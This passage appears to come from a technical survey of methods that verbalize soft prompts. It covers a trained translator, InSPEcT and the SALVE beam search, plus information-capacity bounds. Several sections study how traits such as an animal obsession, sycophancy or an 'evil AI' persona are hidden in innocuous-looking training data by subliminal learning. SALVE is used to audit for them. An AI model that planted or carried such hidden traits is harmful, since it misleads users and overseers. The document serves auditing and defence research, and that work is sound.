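The classification tasks give clearer evidence, because a translation either contains a label or doesn't. On unseen tasks from the synthetic collection, the translator recovered 80% of the labels on average. Its F1 score, which also penalizes wrong labels, was 0.68. These figures imply that roughly three in five of the labels it listed were correct.

For a task with the labels "drum", "piano", "violin", "flute" and "guitar", the translator listed all five and added "harp", "cello" and "banjo", giving a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.77. The additions suggest that the vectors conveyed the theme more precisely than the exact list, and that the translator then named likely members. This strategy would work well for instruments, but it less easily explains a task where the translator recovered exactly the five correct labels, "pity, empathy, compassion, mercy, sorrow".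 A guess made without the vectors would be unlikely to match them, since the translator would have to guess the topic as well as the labels.

Kongsomjit and colleagues also tried the classification translator on soft prompts for the five standard datasets that Ramati and colleagues used. An earlier version of the translator was trained on tasks whose labels could be unrelated to each other.

| Dataset | Labels recovered, earlier version | F1 | Labels recovered, final version | F1 |
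|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 0.33 | 100% | 1.00 |
| SST-5 | 40% | 0.40 | 100% | 0.71 |
| AGNews | 75% | 0.46 | 100% | 0.57 |
| Subj | 100% | 0.57 | 100% | 0.80 |
| TREC | 33% | 0.27 | 83% | 0.62 |

The earlier version found only two of the five ratings in SST-5. Changing the synthetic tasks fixed this, which shows how much the translator depends on training tasks that resemble the one it has to describe. The final version still adds irrelevant words to its answers. For AGNews, it gave the four correct topics along with "contracts", "agreements", "deals", "real", "estate" and "area", so a reader who didn't know the dataset couldn't tell which four were correct.

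In these experiments, a soft prompt didn't have to be accurate to translate well. The one for "pity" and its near-synonyms translated well but was only 41% accurate. Another, for "gps, lidar, braille, sonar, radar", was 93% accurate, yet its translation began with "model, google". Ramati and colleagues, by contrast, had found that descriptions improved with accuracy. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that a weak soft prompt may contain the right instruction even if an 8-billion-parameter model can't carry it out. A simpler explanation is that the labels are ambiguous. With five words for sympathy and sorrow, 41% is about twice the chance rate and may be near the best anyone could do.

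### InSPEcT with one pair of layers

Kongsomjit and colleagues compared their translator with InSPEcT. They chose InSPEcT's source and target layers using training tasks and scored it on other tasks, so the known answers for a test task could not influence the choice of layers.

The search took a lot of computation because each of the 1,024 pairs of layers requires a separate generation for every soft prompt. With only the first 50 training tasks, it took 51,200 generations per collection. Searching over all 539 instruction tasks would have taken more than 550,000.

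| Collection | Measure | Translator | InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic classification | Labels recovered | 80% | 0% |
| Synthetic classification | F1 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | ROUGE-L overlap with the true instruction | 0.252 | 0.143 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Cosine similarity to the true instruction | 0.427 | 0.269 |

With a single pair of layers, InSPEcT recovered no labels. It did much better on the standard datasets, where the researchers tried every pair. Its text for AGNews mentioned business, technology and sports, and its text for Subj included both labels. This contrast supports the suspicion that much of InSPEcT's apparent success depends on finding the right layers for each task.

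The comparison may still be unfair to InSPEcT. InSPEcT worked best with soft prompts from one set of training code and the translator with soft prompts from another, and both collections came from the code that suited the translator. The translator was also trained on thousands of examples of the label-list format, whereas InSPEcT had no training.

InSPEcT's overlap on the instruction tasks was 0.143, even though the text it produces can be completely wrong. For a task about cause and effect, it produced an instruction to make a noun from the first letter of the input. Any text that sounds like an instruction evidently gets some overlap, so the translator's 0.252 overstates how much of each task it recovered.

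### Using the translation as a prompt

When the original Llama model was run with the translations, its outputs averaged about 0.22 in word overlap with the correct output, compared with about 0.70 with the soft prompts. On this basis, the paper claims that the translations retain 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's text.

The researchers got the 0.22 by sampling ten translations of each soft prompt and keeping the one that scored best on the task's training examples. Without this selection, the most probable translation scored 0.18, or 26% of the soft prompt's score. Selecting on training data is reasonable for someone who has the dataset and wants a good prompt. But it adds information from the dataset that didn't come from the soft prompt, and an auditor who has only the soft prompt can't select translations this way.

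The researchers also tried to build the selection into the translator. They fine-tuned it to prefer its best-scoring samples to its worst-scoring ones, a technique called direct preference optimization. After two rounds this reached 0.23 at best, so it gained about as much as selection did.

The 32% is a raw ratio. Because 0.22 is already low, the retained gain depends heavily on the score of a generic prompt with no information about the task. The table shows the retained gain for three generic scores. The last column applies the same formula to the tasks' own written instructions, which scored 0.236 in the researchers' check of their paraphrases.

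| If the generic prompt scores | Single translation (0.18) | Best of ten (0.22) | Written instruction (0.236) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 26% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 13% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.15 | 5% | 13% | 16% |

So the 32% is an upper limit, and the true share could easily be half that. InSPEcT's 13% corresponds to a score of about 0.09, which may be no better than the generic prompt.

On 84% of tasks, the selected translation matched or beat the generic prompt, which contains no information about the task. On the other 16%, it did worse, even though the researchers had picked the best of ten translations. It matched or beat the true instruction on 25% of tasks.

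### The true instruction does little better

The researchers trained the translator to reproduce the written instruction, but that instruction scores only 0.236 (last column of the table), which is 0.016 above the selected translations and 0.464 below the soft prompt. Even a translator that made no mistakes would therefore leave about 97% of the gap between the selected translations and the soft prompt.

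That figure is approximate because the researchers wrote the paraphrases for the training tasks, and the 0.236 may not hold exactly for the 96 validation tasks. In the same check, a randomly chosen paraphrase of each instruction scored 0.269. Measured against that score, the share is 90%. Rewording a correct instruction changed the score by 0.033, twice the difference between the translation and the original instruction.

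Much of the soft prompt's benefit may come from teaching the model the answer format. If the correct output is "Yes" and the model outputs "Yes, this is a question because it asks for information", the answer is right, but only one of its ten words matches. It gets 0.18 under the usual F-score version of ROUGE-L. A model that always output "Yes", whatever the input, would average 0.5 on a task where half the answers are "Yes". A soft prompt trained on thousands of short answers can teach the model to give only the answer, and this alone could raise its score far above that of a model that does the task correctly but gives longer answers. Where a task has labels, scoring only the model's choice of label would separate the effect of format from improvement at the task itself.

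Kongsomjit and colleagues found that few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples in text, worked better than the translations on most tasks. The translations did better on 10 of the 96, including one that asks whether a sentence from a conversation is a question. For that task, the translation told the model to classify a query as "yes" if it is a question and "no" if it is a statement. It scored 0.80 on a larger model, compared with 0.40 for the examples. The soft prompt scored 0.01 on the smaller model, far below the average for soft prompts. The researchers suggest that translation helps when many rules would fit a handful of examples, because a soft prompt can learn from the whole dataset. But for anyone who still has the dataset, putting a few examples in the prompt usually works better and takes far fewer resources.

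The translations scored higher on gpt-4o-mini than on Llama, so Llama's low score is partly due to its difficulty following the text. The higher score doesn't show that gpt-4o-mini benefited from the information learned in the soft prompts, because a capable model can do well with any clear statement of the task, even one not derived from a soft prompt. The translator can't be reused across models, so each new model would need its own collection of soft prompts and its own translator.

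### What the translator leaves out

Two further soft prompts came from real datasets outside both collections. One separates truthful hotel reviews from deceptive ones, and the other separates human-written essays from AI-generated ones. The translator described both tasks correctly. For the hotel reviews, it generated an instruction to label a review "deceptive" if it is a fake meant to mislead readers and "truthful" otherwise.

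That is a good description of the task, but it doesn't explain how the soft prompt gets the model to detect fake reviews. The model might rely on exaggerated praise, a lack of detail about the room, or some accident of how the fake reviews were collected. The translator could hardly learn to describe such cues, because no written instruction in its training data mentioned the cues a soft prompt had picked up. Training it to do so would require soft prompts with known shortcuts, paired with text that names them.

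A translation can also omit information that the soft prompt contains. On 550 of the synthetic classification tasks, the general translator, which was trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, produced text containing only 1.16% of the labels. The classification translator recovers 80% of the labels from soft prompts of this kind, so the information was there to extract. An auditor therefore can't take a feature's absence from the translation as evidence that the soft prompt lacks it.

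Kongsomjit and colleagues attribute some of the omissions to the translator's learned style of writing short, smooth instructions. To get more detail, they wrote the start of the translator's answer. For a task about quadratic equations, the ordinary translation only said to calculate a value with the provided formula. When the answer had to begin with "First, I should", the translator mentioned the quadratic equation, its factored form and its roots. On the 550 classification tasks, an opening that called for a list of classes raised the share of labels included from 1.16% to 2.62%. The researchers point out that this is more than double, but over 97% of the labels were still missing, so style can't be the main reason for the omissions.

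Asking the translator for more detail also gives it more chances to make things up. One validation task gives two statements joined by "because", and the model must judge whether the second could plausibly cause the first. The translation describes this as judging whether the explanation for a "plot hole or inconsistency" is plausible. The labels are right and the question is close, but the plot hole isn't part of the task. A reader with only the translation would have no reason to doubt the invented part, since it is as fluent as the rest.

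Correct translations can contain guesswork too. Once the translating model has recovered the words "truthful", "deceptive" and "review" from the vectors, any language model could write the rest of the hotel instruction. To check for this, a second model could be given only the label words and asked to write an instruction, which could then be compared with the translation. Anything the translation gets right that the second model's instruction doesn't is better evidence of what the vectors contain.

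## Verbalizing and searching by training loss: SALVE

Kongsomjit and colleagues got better text by sampling ten translations of a soft prompt and keeping the one that worked best on the training examples. Hu and colleagues make this kind of selection after every sentence. In their method, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent VErbalization), they ask a model to repeat its own soft prompt and keep the sentences that best help the model predict the soft prompt's training data.

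### A trait hidden in numbers

SALVE's main tests use data from subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, writes something unrelated, such as number sequences, in which a reader can't see the trait. A "student" model trained on the sequences sometimes acquires the trait anyway. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes students that name the cat as their favourite animal and even give answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

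Hu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher. In its system prompt, they told it to love cats, think about them all the time and fill its answers with that love. They asked it to continue short lists such as "796, 689, 494" and kept 10,000 correctly formatted replies. They made similar datasets for dogs, eagles and owls.

*It's Owl in the Numbers* proposes one reason numbers can carry a preference. An instruction that makes "owl" more probable also slightly raises the probability of certain number tokens, such as "087". A single reply would look normal, but a dataset with around 30,000 number tokens can reveal the increase.

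In principle, the teacher's instruction fits such data better than any other text. SALVE tries to find that instruction, or something close to it.

### Building the text one sentence at a time

The method works as follows:

1. Put 128 random vectors where the system prompt would go, and train them on the dataset while the model stays frozen.
2. Leave the trained vectors in place and ask the model to repeat its system prompt. Start its reply, for example with an opening quotation mark, so that it continues with the prompt itself.
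3. Keep four partial texts, all empty at first, and sample 16 possible next sentences for each.
4. Take out the soft prompt, put each of the 64 extended texts in its place as ordinary tokens, and measure the model's loss on 256 training examples.
5. Keep the four texts with the lowest loss and go back to step 3, for up to 12 rounds.
6. Return the text with the lowest loss from any round.

Steps 3 to 5 are a beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and drops the weaker ones. As in PEZ, step 4 computes the score on real tokens.

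Choosing after every sentence can be far more efficient than choosing between finished texts. Suppose a good description needs six good sentences, and the model writes a good one a quarter of the time. Only 1 in 4,096 complete descriptions is good, so a sample of 96 would include a good one about 2% of the time. Picking the best of 16 candidates for each of the six sentences also takes 96 candidates, but it produces a good description 94% of the time, provided good sentences can be identified by their loss as soon as they appear. Hu and colleagues found that the loss of a partial text generally predicts the loss of the full one.

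SALVE depends on the model being able to answer the question in step 2, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this ability is poorly understood. Asking directly failed in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, where the model treated the trained vectors as the nearest text token, usually the space they had started from. SALVE uses many more vectors, starts them at random numbers instead of a token, and asks about the position they occupy. Any of these differences might explain why asking works better in SALVE, though it still often produces a generic prompt.

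### Similar loss, very different behaviour

Hu and colleagues compared SALVE with several other text optimizers, running each five times on each of the four animal datasets. OPRO has a language model, here GPT-5.4-mini, propose prompts from a few training examples and the losses of earlier proposals. AutoDAN uses gradients, as GCG does, but generates the text from left to right and takes each token's probability into account.

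Like SODA, PGD and GBDA optimize weights over the whole vocabulary, an approach called relaxation. After each gradient step, PGD pushes the weights closer to a single token. GBDA learns a score θᵢ for each token i and adds a random number gᵢ, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, before it computes the weights:

wᵢ = exp((θᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

When τ is small, almost all the weight falls on one token, and the chance that it falls on token i is proportional to exp(θᵢ). The model therefore receives input close to real tokens, while the weights still change smoothly enough for gradient descent.

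LARGO, SALVE's precursor, also trains a soft prompt and prompts the model to repeat it. LARGO takes a single answer, uses it as the starting point for a new soft prompt, and continues this process for 25 rounds.

In the table, "gap closed" is the share of the difference in loss between an empty prompt and the true instruction, calculated from the published averages. The fourth column shows how often the model names the animal as its favourite when the recovered text is its system prompt.

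| Prompt | Loss | Gap closed | Model prefers the animal | Texts that name the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.523 | 0% | 4% | – |
| True instruction | 0.410 | 100% | 98% | – |
| OPRO | 0.551 | −25% | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 47% | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG, fluency penalty | 0.517 | 5% | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| AutoDAN | 0.511 | 11% | 6% | 0 of 20 |
| PGD | 0.461 | 55% | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 63% | 9% | 0 of 20 |
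| GBDA, fluency penalty | 0.558 | −31% | 8% | 0 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 65% | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| SALVE, best of N | 0.441 | 73% | 86% | 18 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 76% | 88% | 18 of 20 |

SALVE's loss is only slightly lower than GBDA's, but its text produces the preference almost ten times as often. The text is also readable: for the cat data, one example begins by describing an enthusiastic assistant "with a profound love for cats".

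GBDA's best text for the same data includes "Animals", "likes" and "loving" among fragments of code. A search can apparently lower the loss a good deal by finding words for affection and for animals in general. LARGO's results on the owl data suggest the same. None of its five texts named the owl, and the best one expressed admiration for "Bumblebee like birds". Yet LARGO closed an average of 66% of the gap on the owl data, compared with 57% on the eagle data, where three of five texts named the right animal. An auditor who saw only the losses would have no reason to trust the owl texts less than the eagle texts.

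The comparison isn't perfectly even, because GCG, GBDA and PGD had to keep to the length of the true instruction, about 30 tokens, while SALVE could write up to 256. But the true instruction has the lowest loss in the table, so a better text than any the methods found can fit in about 30 tokens. SALVE also took the least computing time of the methods that ran on the researchers' own hardware, at 1.5 hours per run on an A100, compared with 4 hours for GCG and 8.5 for AutoDAN.

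Hu and colleagues don't report the soft prompt's loss, so the percentages in the table are not retained gains. The true instruction's loss can't be used as a substitute. If the teacher had sampled from its full distribution, no soft prompt could have a lower expected loss than the true instruction. But the teacher chose only from its more probable tokens, so a soft prompt could do better by making the model more confident in those. SALVE's text would have retained 50% of the soft prompt's gain if the soft prompt reached a loss of 0.35, and 92% if it reached only 0.43.

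### What the search and the soft prompt contribute

The "best of N" row comes from a version without beam search, which samples complete texts from the same soft prompt and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It named the animal as often as SALVE did when it scored about as many candidates. One sentence about loving cats is enough here, so it matters little that the model rarely writes six good sentences in a row. On the eagle data, beam search reached a slightly lower loss than best of N (0.440 against 0.443) but named the eagle in four runs, while best of N named it in five.

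The soft prompt does seem to supply the animal. OPRO's proposals were selected by loss in a similar way, from 400 candidates per run, but none of its final texts named an animal. For the cat data, its best text was an instruction to be a "strict numeric puzzle solver". However, OPRO uses a different model, and the number sequences in its instructions may have steered its proposals toward puzzles. A closer control would run SALVE's search with untrained vectors, much like the run without a soft prompt in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*.

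### An instruction that shows in the data

To check that the other optimizers could work at all, Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with an instruction that was easy to spot. The teacher had to answer only with numbers made of the digits 6 and 7, such as "766, 777, 666".

| Method | Gap closed, animals | Gap closed, digits | Model follows the digit rule | Texts that mention the digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
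| OPRO | −25% | 74% | 95% | 5 of 5 |
| GCG | 47% | 82% | 78% | 4 of 5 |
| PGD | 55% | 46% | 3% | 2 of 5 |
| GBDA | 63% | 29% | 1% | 1 of 5 |
| LARGO | 65% | 89% | 96% | 5 of 5 |
| SALVE | 76% | 94% | 99% | 5 of 5 |

OPRO improved the most, since a language model can infer the rule from the examples. GCG's text was still garbled, but it contained "digitsUseONLY" next to a 6 and a 7, and the model usually followed it. The relaxation methods did much worse than GCG, though they had beaten it on the animal data. So a ranking of these methods on one dataset may not hold on another.

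PGD's results also show that mentioning the right thing is weak evidence that a text works. One of PGD's texts included "sixty seventy seven sixth", which matches the digits, but PGD's texts almost never made the model follow the rule.

### When the student doesn't learn

Hu and colleagues extended the experiment to four open models. Two Llama models' animal preferences barely changed after training on their own teachers' numbers, but SALVE still recovered text from those numbers that named the teacher's favourite animal.

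The researchers suspected that the usual training method, LoRA on the inner weight matrices, is a poor way to learn what a system prompt does. They added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt and, in a separate test, trained only the embedding matrix. Both changes strengthened the effect and produced the preference in the Llama students too. Training only the output matrix, which has the same number of weights, did not have a comparable effect. An auditor who finds a trait with SALVE therefore knows something about how the data was produced, but not whether a particular training run will pass the trait on to a student.

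In another test, recovery and learning went together. Hu and colleagues replaced part of Qwen's data with random numbers or with numbers from a teacher that had no preference. As the share of biased data rose, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same point at which the student began to prefer it. (Eagles were an exception, because Qwen students tended to answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal.)

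Diluting the biased examples with unbiased ones makes SALVE's task harder, because a text about loving cats fits the biased examples better but the unbiased ones worse. If it lowers the loss on a biased example by as much as it raises the loss on an unbiased one, it lowers the average loss only when more than half of the examples are biased. With fewer biased examples, a milder text could still lower the average loss, but by less, and a generic text might lower it more.

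### Teachers without an instruction

SALVE did much worse when the bias in the data did not come from an instruction. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) biases the teacher with a steering vector, which is added to the model's activations while it writes. In their version, Hu and colleagues fit the vector to 50 examples of the model naming the target animal and add it at every token position in almost every layer.

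SALVE named the animal in 22 of 108 runs on such data, across three models and nine animals. It succeeded in 14 of 36 runs with Qwen, 5 of 36 with Llama and 3 of 36 with OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Without beam search, it succeeded in only 9 of 108 runs.

Even 22 successes is a generous total, because any text that mentions the animal counts as one. One success for the dog data was a request for a sentence containing the words "dog, cat, owner, park, play", and one for the eagle data was a long list of eagles, owls, falcons and hawks. A reader could not tell from either text which animal the teacher preferred.

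In another 36 runs, the search tried a text that named the animal but selected a different text. Hu and colleagues conclude that a more generic text sometimes fits the data better. In these runs, selecting by loss removed the information an auditor wanted. But some of these mentions may be accidental, since each run tried several hundred texts and words like "cat" and "dog" are common. Counting how often such words appear in a search on unbiased data would show whether this is the case.

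The weaker results make sense, because the argument that the hidden prompt fits best assumes that one exists. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* finds that a single steering vector approximates the teacher's system prompt well in two open models. But a vector fitted by gradient descent can also change the model in ways that no short text reproduces, in which case SALVE can find only the nearest text.

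### Preference data and invented details

The last experiments use real data in place of generated numbers. A preference dataset contains requests x, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) introduced a way to select pairs that favour a hidden instruction s*. A teacher model gives each pair the score

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s*) − log p(y⁻ | x, s*)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

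which measures how much the instruction increases the teacher's preference for y⁺. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can pass on the trait even though the pairs look unrelated to it, and this works across different model architectures.

Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for an instruction to flatter the user and agree with everything, and another 25,000 for an instruction to be an evil AI that wants people to suffer. They ran SALVE three times on each set with each of five models. This time they used the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which is low when a text makes the model favour the preferred responses.

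The theoretical support is weaker here. The researchers prove that the hidden instruction minimizes a variant of DPO in which each pair has a label between 0 and 1 that reflects its score. In their selected data these labels would average about 0.73, but ordinary DPO treats them all as 1, so it keeps rewarding text that shifts the preferences further than the hidden instruction did.

In the evaluation, Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered text and made five guesses about how training would change the model. A second call to Claude checked whether any guess matched the trait. The average success rate was 65% for flattery and 75% for the evil persona, compared with 46% and 44% without beam search. Texts from randomly selected pairs almost always scored zero. One exception was an empty text, which scored 40% for flattery, presumably because flattery is an obvious guess about any chatbot.

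Lower loss doesn't explain why beam search did better. In three of the ten combinations of model and trait, beam search produced texts with a higher loss than the texts produced without it, but they scored better with the auditor. In the combination where beam search lowered the loss the most, from 0.404 to 0.355, the auditor's score fell slightly.

Many of the texts mix the trait with invented details. One flattery text promises only compliments and then warns that the speaker is "very judgmental about carbs", but Claude still identified the trait every time. Another text describes a sarcastic assistant that includes cat pictures in 5% of its replies and bases most of its inside jokes on cats. Claude never identified the trait from that one. The hidden instruction did not mention cats, although cats were the correct answer in the number experiments. Correct and invented details are worded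 with equal confidence, so an auditor with an unfamiliar dataset could not tell them apart by reading the texts.

### What a low loss can confirm

Selecting by loss gives SALVE evidence that the text changes the model's behavior in a way that fits the data, which InSPEcT and the trained translator lack. A fluent but irrelevant text would usually score no better than an empty one, so the search would discard it if it had a better candidate.

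However, SALVE computes the loss for the whole text, not for each statement in it, so a sentence can lower the loss through its tone even if what it states is false. For example, the text about carbs ends by asking whether the reader has a favourite colour. SALVE returns the text with the lowest loss from any round, so adding that question can't have raised the loss on the examples used for scoring. The question may have helped by making the model chattier and friendlier.

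An auditor could test individual statements with the same loss. They could delete the sentence about carbs and score the text again on new examples to see whether that sentence helps lower the loss. They could also replace "cats" with "dogs" in a text from the number data to see whether the data support cats specifically or just affection for animals. Given LARGO's results on the owl data, the difference in loss might be small.

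The tests also don't show whether a recovered text gets the teacher's attitude right. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait, by about the same amount whether the teacher loved or hated it. The students' answers did differ, with 65% naming crimson as their favourite colour when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. All of Hu and colleagues' animal teachers loved their animal, and the measure counts any mention of it. Running SALVE on numbers from a teacher that hates owls would show whether the recovered text expresses the hatred or only mentions owls.

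Finally, a prompt can fit well and still be incomplete, because it may capture only the strongest effect of a dataset. A weaker second trait may then lower the loss too little for the search to keep it. Hu and colleagues suggest dividing the data into groups and finding a separate prompt for each. They have tested SALVE only on datasets that researchers built to contain a known effect, so they could always check whether SALVE had found the right effect.

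## What the lost performance says about information outside the vocabulary

SALVE's best texts fit their data well, but most conversions lose a large part of what the soft prompt added. One possible explanation is that words can't express the lost part. Zhang and colleagues compared a soft prompt for mathematics with written instructions and concluded that "a soft prompt does not learn a message that can be put into words".

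A soft prompt may hold off-vocabulary information, meaning information encoded in positions of embedding space that no token embedding occupies. Text can't put vectors in those positions, but it might produce the same behaviour in another way. A drop in performance after conversion may therefore have causes other than a limit on what text can do.

### Four explanations for a gap

A text prompt may perform worse than the soft prompt it was converted from for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same conversion. The search may have missed a good text. There may be no good text of that length, though a longer one might work. The soft prompt may also fit details of the dataset that a description leaves out.

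Finding one better text of the same length shows that a search failed. AutoPrompt's prompts for GPT-2 XL did worse than handwritten ones until a search with two other models found better prompts for that model. In Hu and colleagues' number experiments, the teacher's own instruction had a lower loss than any text the searches found. SODA recovered far more hidden inputs than PEZ.

It is much harder to show that no text of a given length works, because that is a claim about every such text. Wenliang and colleagues could try all 32,768 prompts of 15 coin flips, but a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10^102 prompts of 20 tokens. Trying every prompt from that vocabulary is practical only for single tokens, since even two tokens allow 16 billion combinations. A researcher could train a soft prompt of one vector, then run the model with each of the 128,256 tokens in its place. Choosing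 the best token by its score on the test examples would overstate how well text performs, so it would be convincing if the soft prompt still did better. Hewitt and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared their one-vector neologisms with synonyms. The synonyms did much worse, but the model had generated them itself, so better single tokens may exist.

If the text performs worse than the soft prompt because it is too short, longer texts for the same soft prompt should perform better. Hewitt and colleagues' long descriptions did nearly as well as the neologisms. In Kongsomjit and colleagues' experiments, a few solved examples in the prompt usually worked better than a short translation. If longer texts don't perform better, the result is harder to interpret, because longer texts are also harder to search for. SODA, for example, rarely recovered inputs of ten tokens.

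To test whether the soft prompt fits details of the dataset, a researcher could add those details to the text prompt and see whether the score rises. They could also test both prompts on a new dataset for the same task, where details learned from the first no longer help. Fitting to the dataset probably explains several of the earlier gaps. The tasks' own written instructions scored far below Kongsomjit and colleagues' soft prompts, which were trained on hundreds of correctly formatted answers. OptiPrompt's vectors learned common answers from their training facts. When a steering vector biased the teacher, SALVE usually failed to name the animal, perhaps because no short instruction would have produced the same data.

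Some of these details take only a few tokens to write down, such as "Answer only yes or no." Others, such as a thousand small adjustments to the probabilities of particular answers, might take a very long text or have no practical wording.

### Points, surfaces and distances

People sometimes say that soft prompts leave the "vocabulary manifold" during training. A manifold is a space that looks flat up close, like the surface of a sphere. Token embeddings are a finite set of separate points, so the phrase is informative only if it means that these points lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the embedding space.

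Whether token embeddings lie on a smooth surface can be tested empirically. On a surface with k dimensions, doubling the radius around a typical point multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^k, so a researcher could estimate k by counting neighbours. If k varied widely from token to token, no single smooth surface would describe the vocabulary. But the test would not show whether text can replace a soft prompt, because even if every token lay exactly on such a surface, almost every point on the surface would correspond to no token.

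Patel and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why soft prompts are hard to read, but don't measure either one. First, the token embeddings are sparse in a very large space, so a trained vector probably ends up far from all of them. Second, the model was trained only on token embeddings, so it may respond erratically to vectors between them.

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues reported in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (2023) that soft prompts occupy different regions of embedding space from natural language. They conclude that comparing a soft prompt directly with text may be misleading. They also warn that because nobody can read soft prompts, someone could use them to manipulate a deployed model.

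The distance varies widely across other measurements. Zhang and colleagues' GPT-OSS vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with their starting tokens. At the other extreme, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes a soft prompt trained to make answers concise. Its top tokens were "London" and words or fragments in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a similarity of about 0.09.

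A cosine similarity of 0.09 may be no better than chance. If token embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, the best match for a random direction among 128,256 tokens would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.10 in 2,048. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that "London" has nothing to do with concise answers.

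A soft prompt's distance from the vocabulary is a poor guide to how much its off-vocabulary information matters. The wayward prompts of Khashabi and colleagues stayed close to irrelevant text and still performed well, so a small displacement from that text's embeddings can encode all the task information.

A large displacement, on the other hand, doesn't mean that text would fail. Melamed and colleagues trained a soft prompt on a model's responses to a hidden text, and with more responses it came to behave like that text. The hidden text had generated the data, so a text with the target behaviour existed wherever the vectors ended up.

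The arithmetic prompts in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* show that information lost in conversion to tokens can be easy to put into words. The soft prompts for addition and multiplication round to the same text, so they differ only in how their vectors are offset from the nearest token embeddings. A person can express that difference with one word, "add" or "multiply".

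### Counting what a prompt could hold

Vectors have much more room for information than tokens do. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits, so a text of 20 tokens carries at most about 339 bits. In the model that Kongsomjit and colleagues used, each vector has 4,096 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, 20 vectors have room for

20 × 4,096 × 16 = 1,310,720 bits

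or almost 4,000 times as much.

For some tasks, this difference would make a gap unavoidable. Suppose a task consists of 1,000 fixed yes-or-no questions whose answers come from coin flips. There are 2^1000 possible lists of answers but only about 2^339 texts of 20 tokens, so almost no list has a text that produces it exactly. If a text stored 339 answers and the model guessed the rest, about 67% would be right. A better code would spread its errors over all the answers, but rate-distortion theory, which deals with lossy compression, limits accuracy on a typical list to about 83%.

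A soft prompt that stored all 1,000 answers would score 100%, while guessing would score 50%. No search could find a 20-token text with a retained gain above about 66% relative to guessing. A 59-token text would have enough bits for the whole list, provided the model could decode them.

Few tasks require anything like this. Each of Kongsomjit and colleagues' synthetic classification tasks has 400 training sentences and five possible labels. Memorizing every training label would take up to 929 bits, more than 20 tokens can carry. But a list of the five labels takes only about 85 bits if each is a single token, and a model that already understands the words can use that list to classify most new sentences. The bound limits only what the prompt adds, and the model already has most of the information an ordinary task needs.

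Most of a soft prompt's capacity may also go unused. A tiny change to one number in a vector alters the stored bits but may not alter any of the model's answers. Training only changes the vectors in ways that lower the loss on the training dataset.

One task in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) is to improve a language model's ordinary next-token prediction, which the model learned in its original training. Even a large soft prompt should have little to add here, and the researchers include the task to demonstrate a case where soft prompting can't improve performance. They note exceptions, such as a soft prompt trained on text from a different distribution, which could help by indicating the kind of text to predict.

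Shortening a soft prompt gives some idea of how much capacity it needs. Zhang and colleagues' 256-vector prompt for mathematics recovered 93.1% of the improvement that reinforcement learning had given the teacher, and a 32-vector prompt recovered 90.0%.

### How much text fits into one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of this room a model can use. For each passage of text, they placed a single trainable vector before it and adjusted the vector by gradient descent to make the frozen model predict every token correctly. They counted a passage as recovered if the model got more than 99% of its tokens right.

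The texts were passages from old books, fan fiction published after October 2024, and random sequences of common words. The fan fiction was too recent for the models to have seen in training, and the random sequences had little grammar or meaning to help the models predict the next word. The bits in the table measure the reduction in the model's uncertainty about the random words. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives those bits as a share of the vector's capacity.

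| Model | Longest book passage | Longest random sequence | Information from the vector (random words) | Share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 tokens | 139 tokens | 1,108 bits | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens | 2,265 bits | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits | 6.9% |

The longest fan fiction passage for Llama-3.1-8B was also 1,568 tokens, so memorization of books doesn't explain the result. The vector contributed a similar amount of information for all three kinds of text, 4,500 to 4,900 bits. Book passages were longer than random sequences because the model could predict many of their words without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues found that a passage fits when the model's total uncertainty about it is below a threshold, whatever its length in tokens.

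Capacity depends on more than the size of the vectors. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have vectors of the same size, but the Llama model recovered about twice as much from them. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better pretraining lets a model use its input vectors more fully. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 of them.

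This is the clearest evidence that vectors can carry information that no text of the same length can. If a model always picks its most probable next token, one-token prompts can produce at most 128,256 different continuations. There are vastly more sequences of 792 random tokens, so one-token prompts can produce almost none of them. Holding the 4,541 bits as text would take about 268 tokens, and they are 13 times what any text of 20 tokens can hold.

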